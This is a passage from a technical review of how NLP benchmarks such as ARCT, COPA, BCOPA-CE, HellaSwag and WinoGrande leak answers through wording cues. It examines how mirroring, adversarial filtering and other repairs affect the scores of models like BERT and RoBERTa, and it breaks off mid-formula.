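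A difference in difficulty may explain part of RoBERTa's advantage on Easy items, but not all of it. An older program by Sasaki and colleagues, which never trained on COPA's items, also scored 6.3 points higher on the Easy ones. But if difficulty were the whole explanation, RoBERTa's advantage should have remained after balanced training, when it scored 88.9% on Easy items and 89.0% on Hard ones. RoBERTa with fixed parameters also lost 6.3 points on Easy items when its classifier trained on balanced data, more than twice the combined spread.

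The best evidence in RoBERTa's favor comes from a test of sensitivity to single words. Kavumba and colleagues calculated how much a small change in a word's internal representation would alter the model's score for an option, as a share of the total for all words. For BERT, balanced training lowered the share for "woman" from 8.0% to 4.8% and for "mother" from 5.2% to 4.0%. They saw no clear trend for RoBERTa. This makes it less likely that RoBERTa relies heavily on a few single words, but it could still use many weak cues or combinations of words.

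RoBERTa probably used the cues, but it depended on them less than BERT did. After ordinary training, it scored 85.3% on the Hard items, which was higher than BERT's score on the Easy ones.

### Why did the two benchmarks disagree?

BERT fell to chance on balanced ARCT but did almost as well on COPA after balanced training. These results come from different combinations of training and test data:

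| Training data | Test data | ARCT | COPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | BERT 71.2% (median) | BERT 76.5% |
| Original | Balanced | BERT 50.5% (median) | not run in 2019 |
| Balanced | Original | older models near chance | BERT 74.5% |
| Balanced | Balanced | BERT above chance, no figure | not run in 2019 |

The ARCT experiment tests whether a model that has had the chance to learn cues can do the task without them. The COPA experiment tests whether a model can learn the task from data in which the cues don't work. A model could fail the first test and pass the second, so the two conclusions don't strictly contradict each other.

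But the design can't explain the whole difference, so something about the tasks themselves must also matter. BERT scored 71.9% on Hard items after original training, which is the closest substitute for the missing COPA result. A model that relied only on cues in the options, as BERT seems to have done on ARCT, would have scored below 50% on those items.

Kavumba and colleagues suggest that ARCT is harder than COPA. Knowing which events go together helps on COPA, as the 71.4% accuracy from word statistics shows, while ARCT requires several steps of reasoning and knowledge of public affairs. Zhou and colleagues had two experts count the reasoning steps in 100 examples from each of their benchmarks. One ARCT argument about comment sections on news sites required three steps. The models' accuracy generally fell as the number of steps rose, although two benchmarks about everyday scenes didn't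 fit this pattern.

More practice in formal logic didn't help with ARCT either. *Critical Thinking for Language Models* (2020) reports that training GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on up to 36,000 artificial arguments raised its accuracy on a general test of language understanding by 5 to 17 points but had no visible effect on ARCT. The arguments were strict deductions about invented people, with statements such as "every workmate of Brad is a classmate of James", so GPT-2 learned nothing from them about monopolies or search engines.

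Kavumba and colleagues' second explanation is that BERT is insensitive to negation. A model whose predictions barely change when "not" is added will choose the same warrant for both claims in an ARCT pair, while mirrored COPA premises give it more information to distinguish them.

Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness with other small edits. They changed items from three benchmarks, including ARCT, so that the right answer switched, and tested models without fine-tuning. BERT-large switched its answer in only 26% of the pairs when the edit added a word, 26% when it deleted one and 27% when it replaced one. RoBERTa-large did somewhat better, at 29%, 33% and 44%. Not all of these edits involved negation, but in the GPT-2 experiment, models also had more trouble with new forms of argument when these contained negations.

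Insensitivity to negation can't fully explain BERT's results, because BERT scored above chance after training on negated claims. If it did so by matching claims to warrants, as Niven and Kao believe, it must have detected some of the changes in the claims. Training on the original items may have done too little to encourage this.

The strength of the cues could explain why. BERT's median on ARCT was 67.5% with the warrants alone and 71.2% with the whole item, so a model in training had little to gain from using the argument. On COPA, RoBERTa scored 59.6% with the options alone and 87.7% with the premise included, so there was much more to gain from using the premise. Nobody has separated this effect from the difficulty of the tasks. Doing so would require a version of ARCT with weaker cues or of COPA with stronger ones.

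### Other models on ARCT

Fine-tuning taught BERT to prefer certain warrants, so a natural comparison is a model that has never trained on ARCT. Zhou and colleagues tested several such models on both versions. They joined the reason, one of the warrants and the claim into a sentence, and did the same with the other warrant. The model's answer was the sentence with the higher average log-probability per word:

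$$\text{Score}(S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \log P(w_k \mid \text{context}_k)$$

Here $w_k$ is the $k$-th of the sentence's $n$ words. Its context is all the other words for BERT and RoBERTa, but only the preceding words for GPT-2. The large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another model from 2019, and the medium version of GPT-2 had these accuracies in per cent:

| Model | Original ARCT | Balanced ARCT |
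|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| BERT | 47.7 | 51.7 |
| XLNet | 56.3 | 57.0 |
| RoBERTa | 54.3 | 59.9 |

Without any training on the task, RoBERTa scored 59.9% on the balanced set, higher than the best of BERT's 20 fine-tuned runs. If Zhou and colleagues used all 888 balanced test items, that score is nearly six standard errors above chance. The items come in pairs, which could make the standard error larger, but even in the worst case the score would still be more than four standard errors above chance.

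GPT-2 and BERT scored below 50% on the original set and above 50% on the balanced one. A fixed bias toward the wrong warrants could cause the low scores on the original items, but it would raise scores on the mirrored items by the same amount and so cancel out across the balanced set. Any accuracy above 50% on that set must therefore come from the argument around the warrants. For RoBERTa, it could reflect some understanding of the argument or a tendency to favor sentences whose negations match.

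Newer models do far better on the original test. In *ArgBench*, Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) prompted three open models from 2024 and 2025 with a description of the task, with and without four worked examples. *ArgBench* reports macro F1, which is close to accuracy when the two answers are equally common. With examples, Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.908, Qwen3 32B 0.876 and Mistral 22B 0.779. People with training had reached 90.9% accuracy on ARCT.

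Lexical cues probably don't explain these scores. Four examples are too few to teach a model the habits of ARCT's writers, and a model using "not" as a cue would score only about 51.5% on the test items. But *ArgBench* doesn't include the balanced set, and the original test has been public since 2018, so the models may have seen it in training.

Asking the models to reason step by step lowered Llama's score to 0.549 and Qwen's to 0.673. Ajjour and colleagues trace part of this drop to the answer format. Llama sometimes ignored the required format. Qwen reached its output limit before answering 78% of the items across all argument-reasoning tasks, and those items were assigned random answers. The low scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models follow an argument.

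### Meta-learning with 100 balanced items

Balanced COPA improved accuracy on Hard items but cost 500 new premises and some accuracy on Easy items. Kavumba, Heinzerling and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Learn to be Right for the Right Reasons*, tried to avoid both costs with meta-learning, a method that adjusts a model according to how well its ordinary training carries over to other data. It has two nested loops:

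1. In the inner loop, the model makes a few ordinary training updates on small batches of original COPA items.
2. In the outer loop, the updated model answers a small batch of balanced items. Its errors there determine how to change the parameters from which the inner loop started.

If the inner loop makes the model prefer options with "a", the balanced batch exposes the error, and the outer loop corrects for it. The method used 450 original items and only 100 balanced ones. The accuracies on the original test set, in per cent, were:

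| Model | Training | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | Original | 90.5 | 83.9 | 86.4 |
| RoBERTa-large | Balanced | 90.0 | 88.1 | 88.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | Meta-learning | 92.6 | 89.7 | 90.8 |
| RoBERTa-base | Original | 80.0 | 71.3 | 74.6 |
| RoBERTa-base | Balanced | 78.4 | 78.1 | 78.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | Meta-learning | 87.9 | 78.4 | 82.0 |

The first two rows repeat the 2019 result. After training on the original data, RoBERTa-large scored more than six points higher on Easy items than on Hard ones, and training on the full balanced set removed most of that gap. RoBERTa-base, a smaller version with 110 million parameters, gained even more on Hard items. This time, Kavumba and colleagues treat a gap between Easy and Hard items as a sign that a model exploits cues, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier conclusion about RoBERTa.

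Meta-learning had the highest scores for both models and needed far fewer mirrored premises than the 500 in Balanced COPA. It needed at most 100, or 50 if only one item in each balanced pair is new. With RoBERTa-large, meta-learning scored two points higher than ordinary balanced training, a difference of ten of the 500 test items. The study does not report how much scores varied between runs, and the difference could be luck.

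RoBERTa-base gained more from meta-learning, but almost entirely on the Easy items. Its accuracy was 9.5 points higher than with balanced training on the Easy items and 0.3 points higher, a single item, on the Hard ones. The gap between the two subsets became 9.5 points, wider than the 8.7 points after original training. By the study's criterion, the smaller model was still using the cues, which still raise accuracy on COPA's unbalanced test set.

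## Which shortcuts survive balancing?

Mirroring defeats every rule based only on the options, because such a rule gives the same answer for both items in a pair. A rule that also uses the stem can give a different answer for each item, possibly for a poor reason.

In one Balanced COPA pair given by Kavumba and colleagues, the task is to choose the cause of each premise from the same two options, "The sun was rising" and "The grass was cut". The original premise is "My body cast a shadow over the grass", and the mirrored one is "The garden looked well-groomed". Someone who knows why gardens look tidy will get both items right. A program that has only learned to associate shadows with the sun and gardens with grass might also get both right, unless the word "grass" in the original premise leads it to choose "The grass was cut".

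Let $s(p,a)$ be the strength of the association between a premise $p$ and an option $a$. A program that always picks the more strongly associated option gets both items right if

$$s(p,a_1) > s(p,a_2) \quad\text{and}\quad s(p',a_2) > s(p',a_1)$$

Both conditions can hold for every pair in a balanced set, so a program with no information about causes could reach 100% in item accuracy and pair accuracy.

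### Matching by topic

In 2021, the developers of BCOPA-CE, a test set derived from COPA, looked for this shortcut. They found that a program that measures how similar two sentences are in meaning scored 66.8% on COPA. BERT scored only slightly higher after fine-tuning on COPA, at 69.5%, but it may have used a different method.

For a more direct test, they added a third option to every item, a copy of the premise. No event causes itself, so a person would never choose the copy, but no other sentence is as similar to the premise. The models score each option separately, so they can handle a third one without retraining. In a control run, the extra option was a random sentence from elsewhere in the test set. The table gives accuracy in per cent for four models, including ALBERT, another relative of BERT:

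| Model | COPA training, random sentence added | COPA training, premise added | Balanced training, random sentence added | Balanced training, premise added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 59.3 | 11.6 | 63.3 | 13.0 |
| RoBERTa | 83.3 | 66.7 | 85.6 | 65.7 |
| ALBERT | 86.7 | 71.9 | 86.4 | 61.2 |
| DeBERTa | 90.8 | 77.9 | 91.1 | 78.9 |

Adding the copy as a third option doesn't change the scores of the other two, so a model that was right with two options can only become wrong by choosing the copy. BERT's accuracy fell from 69.5% with two options to 11.6% with three, so it switched from the correct answer to the copy in about 58% of all items. The older program by Sasaki and colleagues, which estimates causal strength from word statistics, had no drop in accuracy.

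An option that repeats the premise is strange, though, and the training items never included one, so the models had no chance to learn that it is wrong. The experiment shows that similarity can raise an option's score a great deal, but not how often similarity determines which of two ordinary COPA options a model picks, since those options usually belong to the same scene.

Training on Balanced COPA made the problem worse in three of the four models. ALBERT's loss compared with the control run grew from about 15 points to 25. The changes were smaller for BERT (48 to 50 points) and RoBERTa (17 to 20), and DeBERTa's loss shrank slightly. There are no figures for the variation between runs, so only ALBERT's change is clearly large. The developers suspect that models learn more from similarity when each pair of options appears twice in training. This is plausible, since a model can still use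 the match with the premise after balancing has made the wording of the options unhelpful.

### Ignoring the question

In these experiments, researchers use sentence order instead of words to indicate to the model whether a COPA item asks for a cause or an effect. They put the presumed cause before the presumed effect.

BCOPA-CE's developers hid the question by randomizing the order that indicates it, so half of the items asked the wrong question, to which neither option is a proper answer. They reasoned that a model that uses the question should score 50% on those items and its usual accuracy on the rest. That would give BERT an average of 59.8%, but it scored 69.0%, almost as much as with the right questions. DeBERTa scored 87.8% instead of the expected 70.8%. The program by Sasaki and colleagues scored 61.1%, close to its expected 60.4%.

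The expected figure is probably too low. COPA's distractors are designed to have no clear causal link to the premise, so few items force a choice between a cause and an effect, and a model that ignores which one the question asks for loses little accuracy. Suppose people are asked for an effect of a stain coming out of a shirt and can choose only between bleaching the shirt and patching it. Neither is an effect, but most people would choose bleaching because patching has nothing to do with stains.

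### A test that balances the question

BCOPA-CE requires a model to choose between a cause and an effect. Five fluent English speakers took the 500 premises in COPA's test set, kept each correct answer and replaced the distractor with a new event that answers the opposite question. For example, COPA asks for an effect of "The accident was my fault", and the correct answer is "I felt guilty". The new option is a cause, "I was absent-minded". Each premise appears in two items with the same two options, one asking for the cause and the other for the effect, which gives 1,000 items.

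Mirroring can also keep the premise the same and change only the question. Each option is correct once, so the wording of the options alone doesn't reveal the answer. This holds more fixed rules to chance than Balanced COPA does, because any rule that uses the premise and the options but ignores the question gives the same answer twice and scores exactly 50%. This includes every rule based on the similarity between premise and option.

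People found the items easy. The majority answer of three readers was correct for 99% of the items that keep COPA's question and for all of those with the opposite question, compared with 98% for the original test. The models did much worse. The table gives their accuracy in per cent, averaged over up to 20 runs:

| Model | COPA test | BCOPA-CE | BCOPA-CE after balanced training | BCOPA-CE with an added loss term |
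|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 69.5 | 51.5 | 51.1 | 64.1 |
| RoBERTa | 86.3 | 73.0 | 69.2 | 83.9 |
| ALBERT | 88.0 | 80.5 | 71.4 | 86.7 |
| DeBERTa | 91.6 | 72.3 | 69.8 | 86.3 |

BERT scored 51.5%, about what a model would score if it ignored the question. DeBERTa, the best model on COPA, fell by 19 points to 72.3%. If all its errors came from giving the same answer to both questions, it answered both correctly for about 45% of the premises.

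Training on Balanced COPA lowered all four scores on BCOPA-CE by 0.4 to 9.1 points and raised all four on COPA's Hard items by 1.1 to 8.1 points. Balancing the options thus made the models rely less on wording, but also less on the question.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) offers a possible explanation. It separates the robust features of a text, which determine the answer, from spurious ones that merely accompany it. An editor who reverses the answer should ideally change all the robust features and leave the spurious ones alone. If the editor changes only some robust features, the unchanged ones occur with both answers, and a model trained on the resulting data gives them too little weight. In a simplified mathematical model, training on such incomplete edits can cause more errors than training without edited data.

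Mirrored COPA items are incomplete in this sense. The writers changed the premise but kept the question, so if the original question was about a cause, the mirrored one is too. Because the question is the same in both items of a pair, it can't help distinguish their correct answers, which would make a model less likely to learn to use it. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it by training on pairs that also reverse the question.

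The last column of the table shows a repair that needs no new items. During training, the developers also showed the model each item with the wrong question and penalised it for preferring either option:

$$L = (1-\lambda)\,L_{CE} + \lambda\,(z_0^r - z_1^r)^2$$

Here $L_{CE}$ is the usual training loss for wrong answers, $z_0^r$ and $z_1^r$ are the model's scores for the two options under the wrong question, and the weight $\lambda$ was 0.01. The added term raised DeBERTa's accuracy from 72.3% to 86.3% on BCOPA-CE and from 91.6% to 92.2% on COPA.

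DeBERTa's answers to one item suggest what changed. The item says that a man's voice projected clearly throughout an auditorium and asks for the cause. DeBERTa chose "Everyone heard him", an effect, after ordinary training, but chose "He spoke into the microphone" after training with the added term. However, the term trains models to be sensitive to the question, which is what BCOPA-CE measures, so the gain doesn't prove that they rely less on similarity elsewhere.

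Similarity also somewhat influences larger and newer models. *CLEAR-3K* (Liu, Baraniuk and Sonkar, 2025) gave 21 open models pairs of statements from school exams and asked whether one explains the other. In one pair, the statements are that the cerebellum controls movement and posture and that the medulla controls coughing and sneezing. Both are true and concern the brain, but neither explains the other.

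Liu and colleagues measured how similar the statements in each pair were, on a scale where most pairs fell between 0.4 and 0.7. Among pairs with no explanatory link, the mean similarity was 0.580 for those Qwen3-14B wrongly accepted and 0.547 for those it correctly rejected. This difference is too large to be chance, but it is less than half of the usual variation between pairs, so similarity can explain only a small part of the model's errors. Liu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models rely heavily on similarity.

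### Shortcuts that combine stem and option

VQA v2, which pairs many questions with two images that call for different answers, has the same weakness. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) searched the training data for simple rules that predict an answer from words in the question, objects in the image, or both. The search found about 1.12 million rules, and roughly 90% of them combined words with objects.

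One rule answers "tennis" whenever the question contains "what" and "sport" and the image contains a racket. It was right for 98% of the 667 training examples it applied to and 99% of the 291 validation examples. Pairing each question with a second image doesn't weaken this rule, because an image that shows a different sport usually has no racket. The rule fails when the question is about a soccer field in the background of a tennis picture.

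To see whether models use such rules, Dancette and colleagues collected the 63,298 validation examples for which every applicable rule gives a wrong answer. UpDown, a model that first detects the objects in an image, scored 63.5% on the whole validation set but 33.9% on these examples. Three other models lost between 28 and 31 points. Part of the loss must come from these examples being harder, since they contain more of the unusual scenes and fewer of the most common answers. But UpDown and another model gave the same answers as some of the rules, even where the rules were wrong.

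In ARCT, the matching negations in claim and warrant are a cue of the same kind.

### Can anyone balance everything?

Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that balancing combinations of words as well as single words can't work in general. In their example of "very good", "not bad", "very bad" and "not good", every word is balanced, but each pair still predicts the answer. A model that memorised the pairs would have to guess when given "good" alone.

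Removing this shortcut means balancing the pairs of words. Schwartz and Stanovsky show the consequence with XOR ("exclusive or"), a function of two inputs that equals 1 if exactly one of them is 1:

| First input | Second input | Label | Label of the added copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the four original rows, each input is balanced on its own. When the first input is 0, for example, the label is 0 once and 1 once. A model can still learn the function by looking at both inputs together. Balancing the pairs as well requires adding a copy of every row with the opposite label. Each pair of inputs then has both labels, so no model can do better than guessing.

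The four phrases have the same structure as XOR. If "very" and "good" stand for 0 and "not" and "bad" for 1, a phrase is negative exactly when XOR equals 1. Balancing the pairs would require items in which "very good" is negative and "not good" is positive. Those items would remove the shortcut, but the labels would no longer reflect what "not" means. Similarly, if the longest text in a dataset has $n$ words, balancing every combination of up to $n$ words leaves no relation between the texts and their labels.

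Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether there is a middle point at which the shortcuts are gone and the task is still learnable. Mirrored multiple-choice items fall between the two extremes. Mirroring balances every combination of words within the options, however long, but necessarily leaves combinations of stem and option unbalanced. To balance those too, a writer would have to add an item whose correct answer is that a woman trembles because she is in a good mood.

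A test designer then has to decide whether each remaining combination is a shortcut or part of what the benchmark is supposed to test. COPA is supposed to test links like the one between trembling and nervousness, whereas matching negations in ARCT are a shortcut.

### Defaults worth keeping

Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that complete balance would be desirable. Texts leave much unsaid, and readers fill the gaps with defaults. In 2022, a reader asked to name the president of the United States would have said Joe Biden, but the right answer changes if the conversation is about 2019 or the television series *The West Wing*. People are usually happy to receive a gift, though a particular one may disappoint them. Training data that balanced out such regularities would not teach them to a model.

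They recognise limits to this argument. A dataset can balance the general claim that Biden is president without balancing the claim that he was president in 2022. Some defaults are also wrong, such as guessing that a country's biggest city is its capital, which fails for Turkey. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which developers have good reason to remove.

These objections apply mainly to training data. A model learns its defaults from that data, and balancing it could weaken useful defaults along with those that come from accidents of wording. For example, if some options describe events that are more likely in general, a model trained on mirrored pairs learns to ignore that likelihood, even though it would help when the stem doesn't settle the answer.

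Models aren't trained on the test set, so balancing it can't take knowledge away from them. A model that associates gifts with happiness can still use that association to answer an item about a gift, but preferring the happy option when the stem gives no reason to doesn't raise its score. The objection to balancing therefore applies much more to Balanced COPA, which changed the training data, than to ARCT's balanced test set. Schwartz and Stanovsky themselves suggest putting effort into large test sets instead of large training sets, and teaching models a task with few examples or none.

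Their argument limits what we can conclude from a high score on a balanced set. The score rules out a method that reads only the options, but the model may still have used a combination of words such as "racket" and "sport".

Schwartz and Stanovsky also concede that balancing removes *some* misleading correlations and can improve performance on new data. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) supports this, reporting that models trained on texts together with their edited versions appear to rely less on irrelevant words and to do better on texts from other sources. The losses on BCOPA-CE show that such gains can come with worse performance elsewhere, so a developer who balances training data needs more than one kind of test.

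### Traces of editing

Mirrored items can also contain a shortcut that the original items lacked. Writers added the new stems later, under different instructions, and the wording may reveal this. Kavumba and colleagues published mirrored premises such as "The shirt did not have a hole anymore" and "The woman did not tolerate her friend's difficult behavior anymore". Negating a situation is an easy way to reverse an answer, and if many writers did this, "not" and "anymore" would mark a premise as mirrored. An inserted detail, like the word "someone's" in the item about the package, could do the same.

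Recognising a mirrored premise isn't enough to find the key. The model also has to know which option the old cues favour, so that it can follow them in original items and do the opposite in mirrored ones. Let $c$ be the accuracy of the old cues on original items and $q$ the share of premises that the model correctly identifies as original or mirrored. If the two are independent, the model's accuracy on the balanced set is

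$$qc + (1-q)(1-c) = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(q-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)\left(c-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

A model that sees only the options scores 59.6% on COPA. If a model could also identify every premise as original or mirrored, it would still score 59.6% on the balanced set, so balancing would have no effect. If it identified 80% of the premises correctly, it would score 55.8%. If it could only guess, it would identify 50% of them, and the cues would cancel as intended, leaving it with a score of 50%.

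Such a model could even keep using the old cues on COPA's test set, which contains only original premises. However, RoBERTa did equally well on Easy and Hard items after training on Balanced COPA, which is some evidence that it did not rely on the cues when premises looked original. ARCT is probably less exposed to this problem, because most of its negated claims came from the same debates as the original ones. For any balanced set, a researcher can estimate $q$ by training a classifier on the stems alone to distinguish original stems from added ones.

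Gardner and colleagues warn that a careless editing procedure can introduce cues even into a dataset that had none. They suggest using different procedures for training and test data, so that a model can't apply what it learned about the training edits to the test data.

*ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an edit can reveal in a different task, in which a model judges whether a set of passages contains every fact needed to answer a question. For example, the question might ask where a film's director was born. One passage names the director, and a later one gives that person's birthplace. Replacing the name in only one passage breaks the link between them.

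Han and colleagues built up to three versions of each set of passages:

- the original, with the chain intact
- a broken version, with a different name in the later passage only
- a control version, with the same new name in both passages, so that the text is edited but the chain is intact

A fourth version, with a broken chain and no edit, is impossible. The usual test compares the original with the broken version, where the edit and the broken chain always occur together. The control version, which has an edit but an intact chain, separates them. A model that follows the chain should prefer the control version to the broken one and have no preference between the original and the control.

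The main experiment used 2,276 sets from HotpotQA, a collection of questions that need facts from two passages. The table shows how often three systems gave the higher score to the version named first, with ties counted as half:

| System | Original over broken | Control over broken | Original over control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Simple classifier on Qwen3.8-27B's internal state | 99.5% | 69.2% | 93.2% |
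| Qwen3.8-27B, prompted | 96.9% | 82.1% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B, prompted | 85.9% | 82.2% | 54.6% |

On the usual test, the classifier scores nearly perfectly and Gemma scores lowest. But the classifier, which was trained on original and broken versions from another dataset, mostly reacts to the edit. It gives the control version a lower score almost as reliably as it does a broken one. Gemma hardly reacts to the edit, and it distinguishes intact from broken chains as well as the prompted Qwen model does.

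The comparison is a little unfair to the classifier, because the control version has two edited passages and the broken version has only one. When Han and colleagues edited both passages in the broken version too, the classifier's sensitivity to the chain rose to nearly match its sensitivity to edits. Most of the trained systems reacted more to the edit than to the chain on the HotpotQA dataset, but most did the reverse on the 2WikiMultiHopQA dataset.

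Another baseline shows how much the edit alone reveals. Han and colleagues used a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to score how probable each passage's text was, one passage at a time. This method can't detect a broken chain because it never compares two passages, yet on 2,214 of the HotpotQA sets it ranked the original above the broken version 99.7% of the time.

They then balanced the edits much as mirroring balances options. They used two replacement names, $Y$ and $Z$, to make four versions of each set. With the earlier passage's name listed first, the intact versions are $(Y,Y)$ and $(Z,Z)$, and the broken ones are $(Y,Z)$ and $(Z,Y)$. Each edited passage appears once in an intact set and once in a broken one, so a method that scores passages separately and adds up the results gains nothing. If it scores $Y$ above $Z$ in the earlier passage, this helps in comparing $(Y,Y)$ with $(Z,Y)$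 and hurts equally in comparing $(Z,Z)$ with $(Y,Z)$.

All 11 systems passed this stricter test, choosing the intact version in 81% to 98% of comparisons. A program that only checks whether the name in the earlier passage is the title of the later one chose correctly every time. Balancing removed the clues within each passage but left a simple match between passages, just as balancing COPA's options leaves a match between option and premise.

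The near-perfect score from edits alone is unlikely to carry over to mirrored questions. In the usual test, only the broken sets contain an edit, so noticing the edit is enough. In a mirrored set, noticing that the stem was edited helps a model find the key only if it combines that with a cue in the options. The edits also differ, because putting a new name into an existing passage often makes it read oddly, whereas people wrote whole sentences for Balanced COPA.

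A test designer can still use the idea of an edited control by having the same people write two new premises for each pair of options, one to make each option correct, and leaving the original premise out of the test. For the options "She was in a good mood" and "She was nervous", they might write "The woman whistled a tune" and "The woman bit her nails". Both premises are new, so recognising an edited premise no longer helps. This doubles the amount of writing and the number of items to check.

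## How does balancing compare with other repairs?

Mirroring requires people to write a new stem for every item and check it. Many benchmark makers have instead rewritten the wrong answers, deleted items whose wording reveals the answer, or changed the question format. Some of these repairs take much less work than mirroring, and a few work on items that can't be mirrored. But most remove only the cues that a particular person or model has found.

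### Writing new wrong answers

In Story Cloze, the same person wrote the right and wrong endings for each four-sentence story, so that personal style wouldn't reveal the answer. Nine simple programs scored close to chance. But in 2017, Schwartz and colleagues reached 72.4% without using the stories. Their classifier used only an ending's length, its short sequences of words and word classes, and its four-character sequences. The best system at the time, which used the stories, scored 74.7%.

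Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, examined what gave the endings away. Wrong endings contained "not" more often, and also "pizza", perhaps because a writer who needs a wrong object thinks of a common one. Sharma and colleagues then collected 5,000 new five-sentence stories and tried two ways of getting wrong endings:

1. Workers read the first four sentences and wrote a right and a wrong ending, as before. Both endings had to stay on the story's subject, have a similar tone where possible, and differ by no more than two words in length.
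2. Workers read the whole story and changed its last sentence so that the story no longer made sense. The new sentence had to make sense on its own and stay within three words of the old length, and workers could not simply insert "not".

A classifier that saw only the endings scored 71.5% on the original test, 70.9% with the first method and 69.5% with the second, so the stricter instructions hardly helped. Sharma and colleagues preferred the second method, had three people check each story with each ending, and kept only the stories on which all three agreed. The resulting version 1.5 has 1,571 stories for validation and 1,571 for testing. The endings-only classifier scored 64.4% on it. Most of the drop came after the checking, though the amount of training data may also have changed. The score of the program that did best on the original test fell from 77.6% to 60.8%, below that of the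 endings-only classifier.

Cui, Che and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, found more cues when they tested a stronger model, based on BERT, on both versions. From the endings alone, it scored 80.6% on the original and 69.1% on version 1.5, compared with 90.1% and 82.0% when the stories were included. The endings alone therefore accounted for about three quarters of its gain over chance on the original and 60% on version 1.5. The revision helped, but it did not limit what the next model could extract, whereas a mirrored set holds any fixed options-only rule to 50%.

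Mirroring Story Cloze might not require new stories. Cui and colleagues found that removing the fourth sentence lowered their model's score on version 1.5 by 7 points, while removing any other sentence lowered it by at most 0.1. In one story, a boy takes Gina's pencils, and she marches to his desk and begins yelling. The two possible endings are that she was very angry or very calm. Changing the fourth sentence so that she quietly asks for the pencils back would make the calm ending the better one.

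### Filtering out what a model can solve

Adversarial filtering leaves the search for cues to a program. Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, introduced it for a benchmark of 113,000 questions about video captions, in which a model chooses the most likely of four endings. The procedure has five steps:

1. A language model writes 1,023 wrong endings for each caption.
2. A program splits the captions at random and trains a classifier on 80% of them to distinguish real endings from generated ones.
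3. In the other 20%, the program replaces wrong endings that the classifier recognises with generated endings that it finds more convincing.
4. The program repeats the second and third steps, with a new split each time, until the classifier does little better than guessing.
5. Crowd workers remove generated endings that are gibberish or that fit better than the real one.

The classifier used only stylistic features, such as length and common words. Its accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. The best models of the time scored below 60% on the finished benchmark, compared with 88% for people.

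BERT came out in the same year and scored 86.7% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that it scored 74.8% without the captions, and still scored 60.4% when they also shuffled the words of each ending. They tried using BERT as the filter, but its accuracy on endings from SWAG's generator never fell below about 75%. A filter can only choose among the wrong endings the generator produces, and none of these were convincing enough. For HellaSwag, they therefore used a better generator, OpenAI's first GPT model, and kept BERT as the filter. BERT scored 47.3% on the new dataset, and people scored 95.6%.

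HellaSwag's wrong endings fooled BERT but don't fool newer models. Chizhov, Changalidis and colleagues (2025), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, removed the context from HellaSwag's items and found that about 68% of models' answers stayed the same. Qwen 2.5 32B picked the right ending for about 62% of the items without the context and 84% with it. They also used a language model to label the items, and it marked 85.1% as having wildly implausible text among the wrong endings, such as advice to improve a car seat with "vinyl, vinyl, vinyl, or vinyl seats".

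Filtering can also delete whole items instead of replacing their wrong answers. Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) did this in *WinoGrande* with sentences like the one about the trophy and the suitcase, which crowd workers had written in mirrored pairs. They used RoBERTa to turn about 47,000 sentences into lists of numbers. In each round, they trained 64 simple classifiers, each on a random sample of 10,000 sentences, and had each one predict the answers to the rest. They then deleted up to 500 sentences, starting with those the classifiers most often got right. They deleted a sentence only if at least 75% of the predictions for it were correct. This left 12,282 sentences.

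The filter removed some pairs with shortcuts that use the stem, and mirroring leaves such shortcuts in place. In one deleted pair, a monkey enjoys some balls but ignores some blocks because he finds them "exciting" in one sentence and "dull" in the other. A program can solve both by matching the positive word to the toy the monkey likes and the negative word to the other.

But the filter also broke up pairs. About a third of the remaining sentences have no partner, so their options are no longer balanced. Always deleting both sentences of a pair would avoid this. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) adds that word associations are enough to solve many of the surviving sentences.

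### A filter that failed against a stronger model

A Ukrainian exam shows how much a filter depends on the model it uses. Ukraine's Higher Qualification Commission of Judges publishes the questions and answers from its exam for appellate court candidates. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, extracted 11,990 of these four-option questions. One asks what a person under 14 may do independently. The correct answer is "Perform minor everyday transactions", and one distractor is "Perform various everyday transactions". Someone who knows that the Civil Code uses the word "minor" can reject this distractor without reading the question.

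Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, picked the correct answer in 38.3% of the items from the options alone. Simple rules explain little of this, since always choosing A gets 28.9% right and choosing the option with the most words gets 30.1%. Searching 280,059 editions of Ukrainian laws for the options' opening words got 12.8%, because the search singled out one option in only a fifth of the items.

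To filter the exam, Ovcharov showed Haiku each item's options without the question, in eight random orders, and removed the item if Haiku picked the key at least five times. Guessing would reach that threshold on 2.7% of items. Haiku was right all eight times on 1,419 items, while guessing would be expected to do so on fewer than one. The filter kept 8,128 items, about two thirds of the exam, and Haiku then scored 20.4% on them, still without the questions. This is below the 25% expected from guessing because the filter tends to keep items in which Haiku prefers a distractor.

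GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model that wasn't used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same 8,128 items without the questions and 95.8% on a sample of those items with the questions.

Before comparing models, Ovcharov corrected for position habits. The exam's options appeared in their published order, and the key was A in 29.0% of the remaining items but D in only 22.3%. A model that likes A would therefore beat 25% without reading anything. Let $q_j$ be the share of a model's answers that fall on position $j$, and $g_j$ the share of items with the key there. The score that the habit alone would earn is

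$$h = \sum_{j} q_j\, g_j$$

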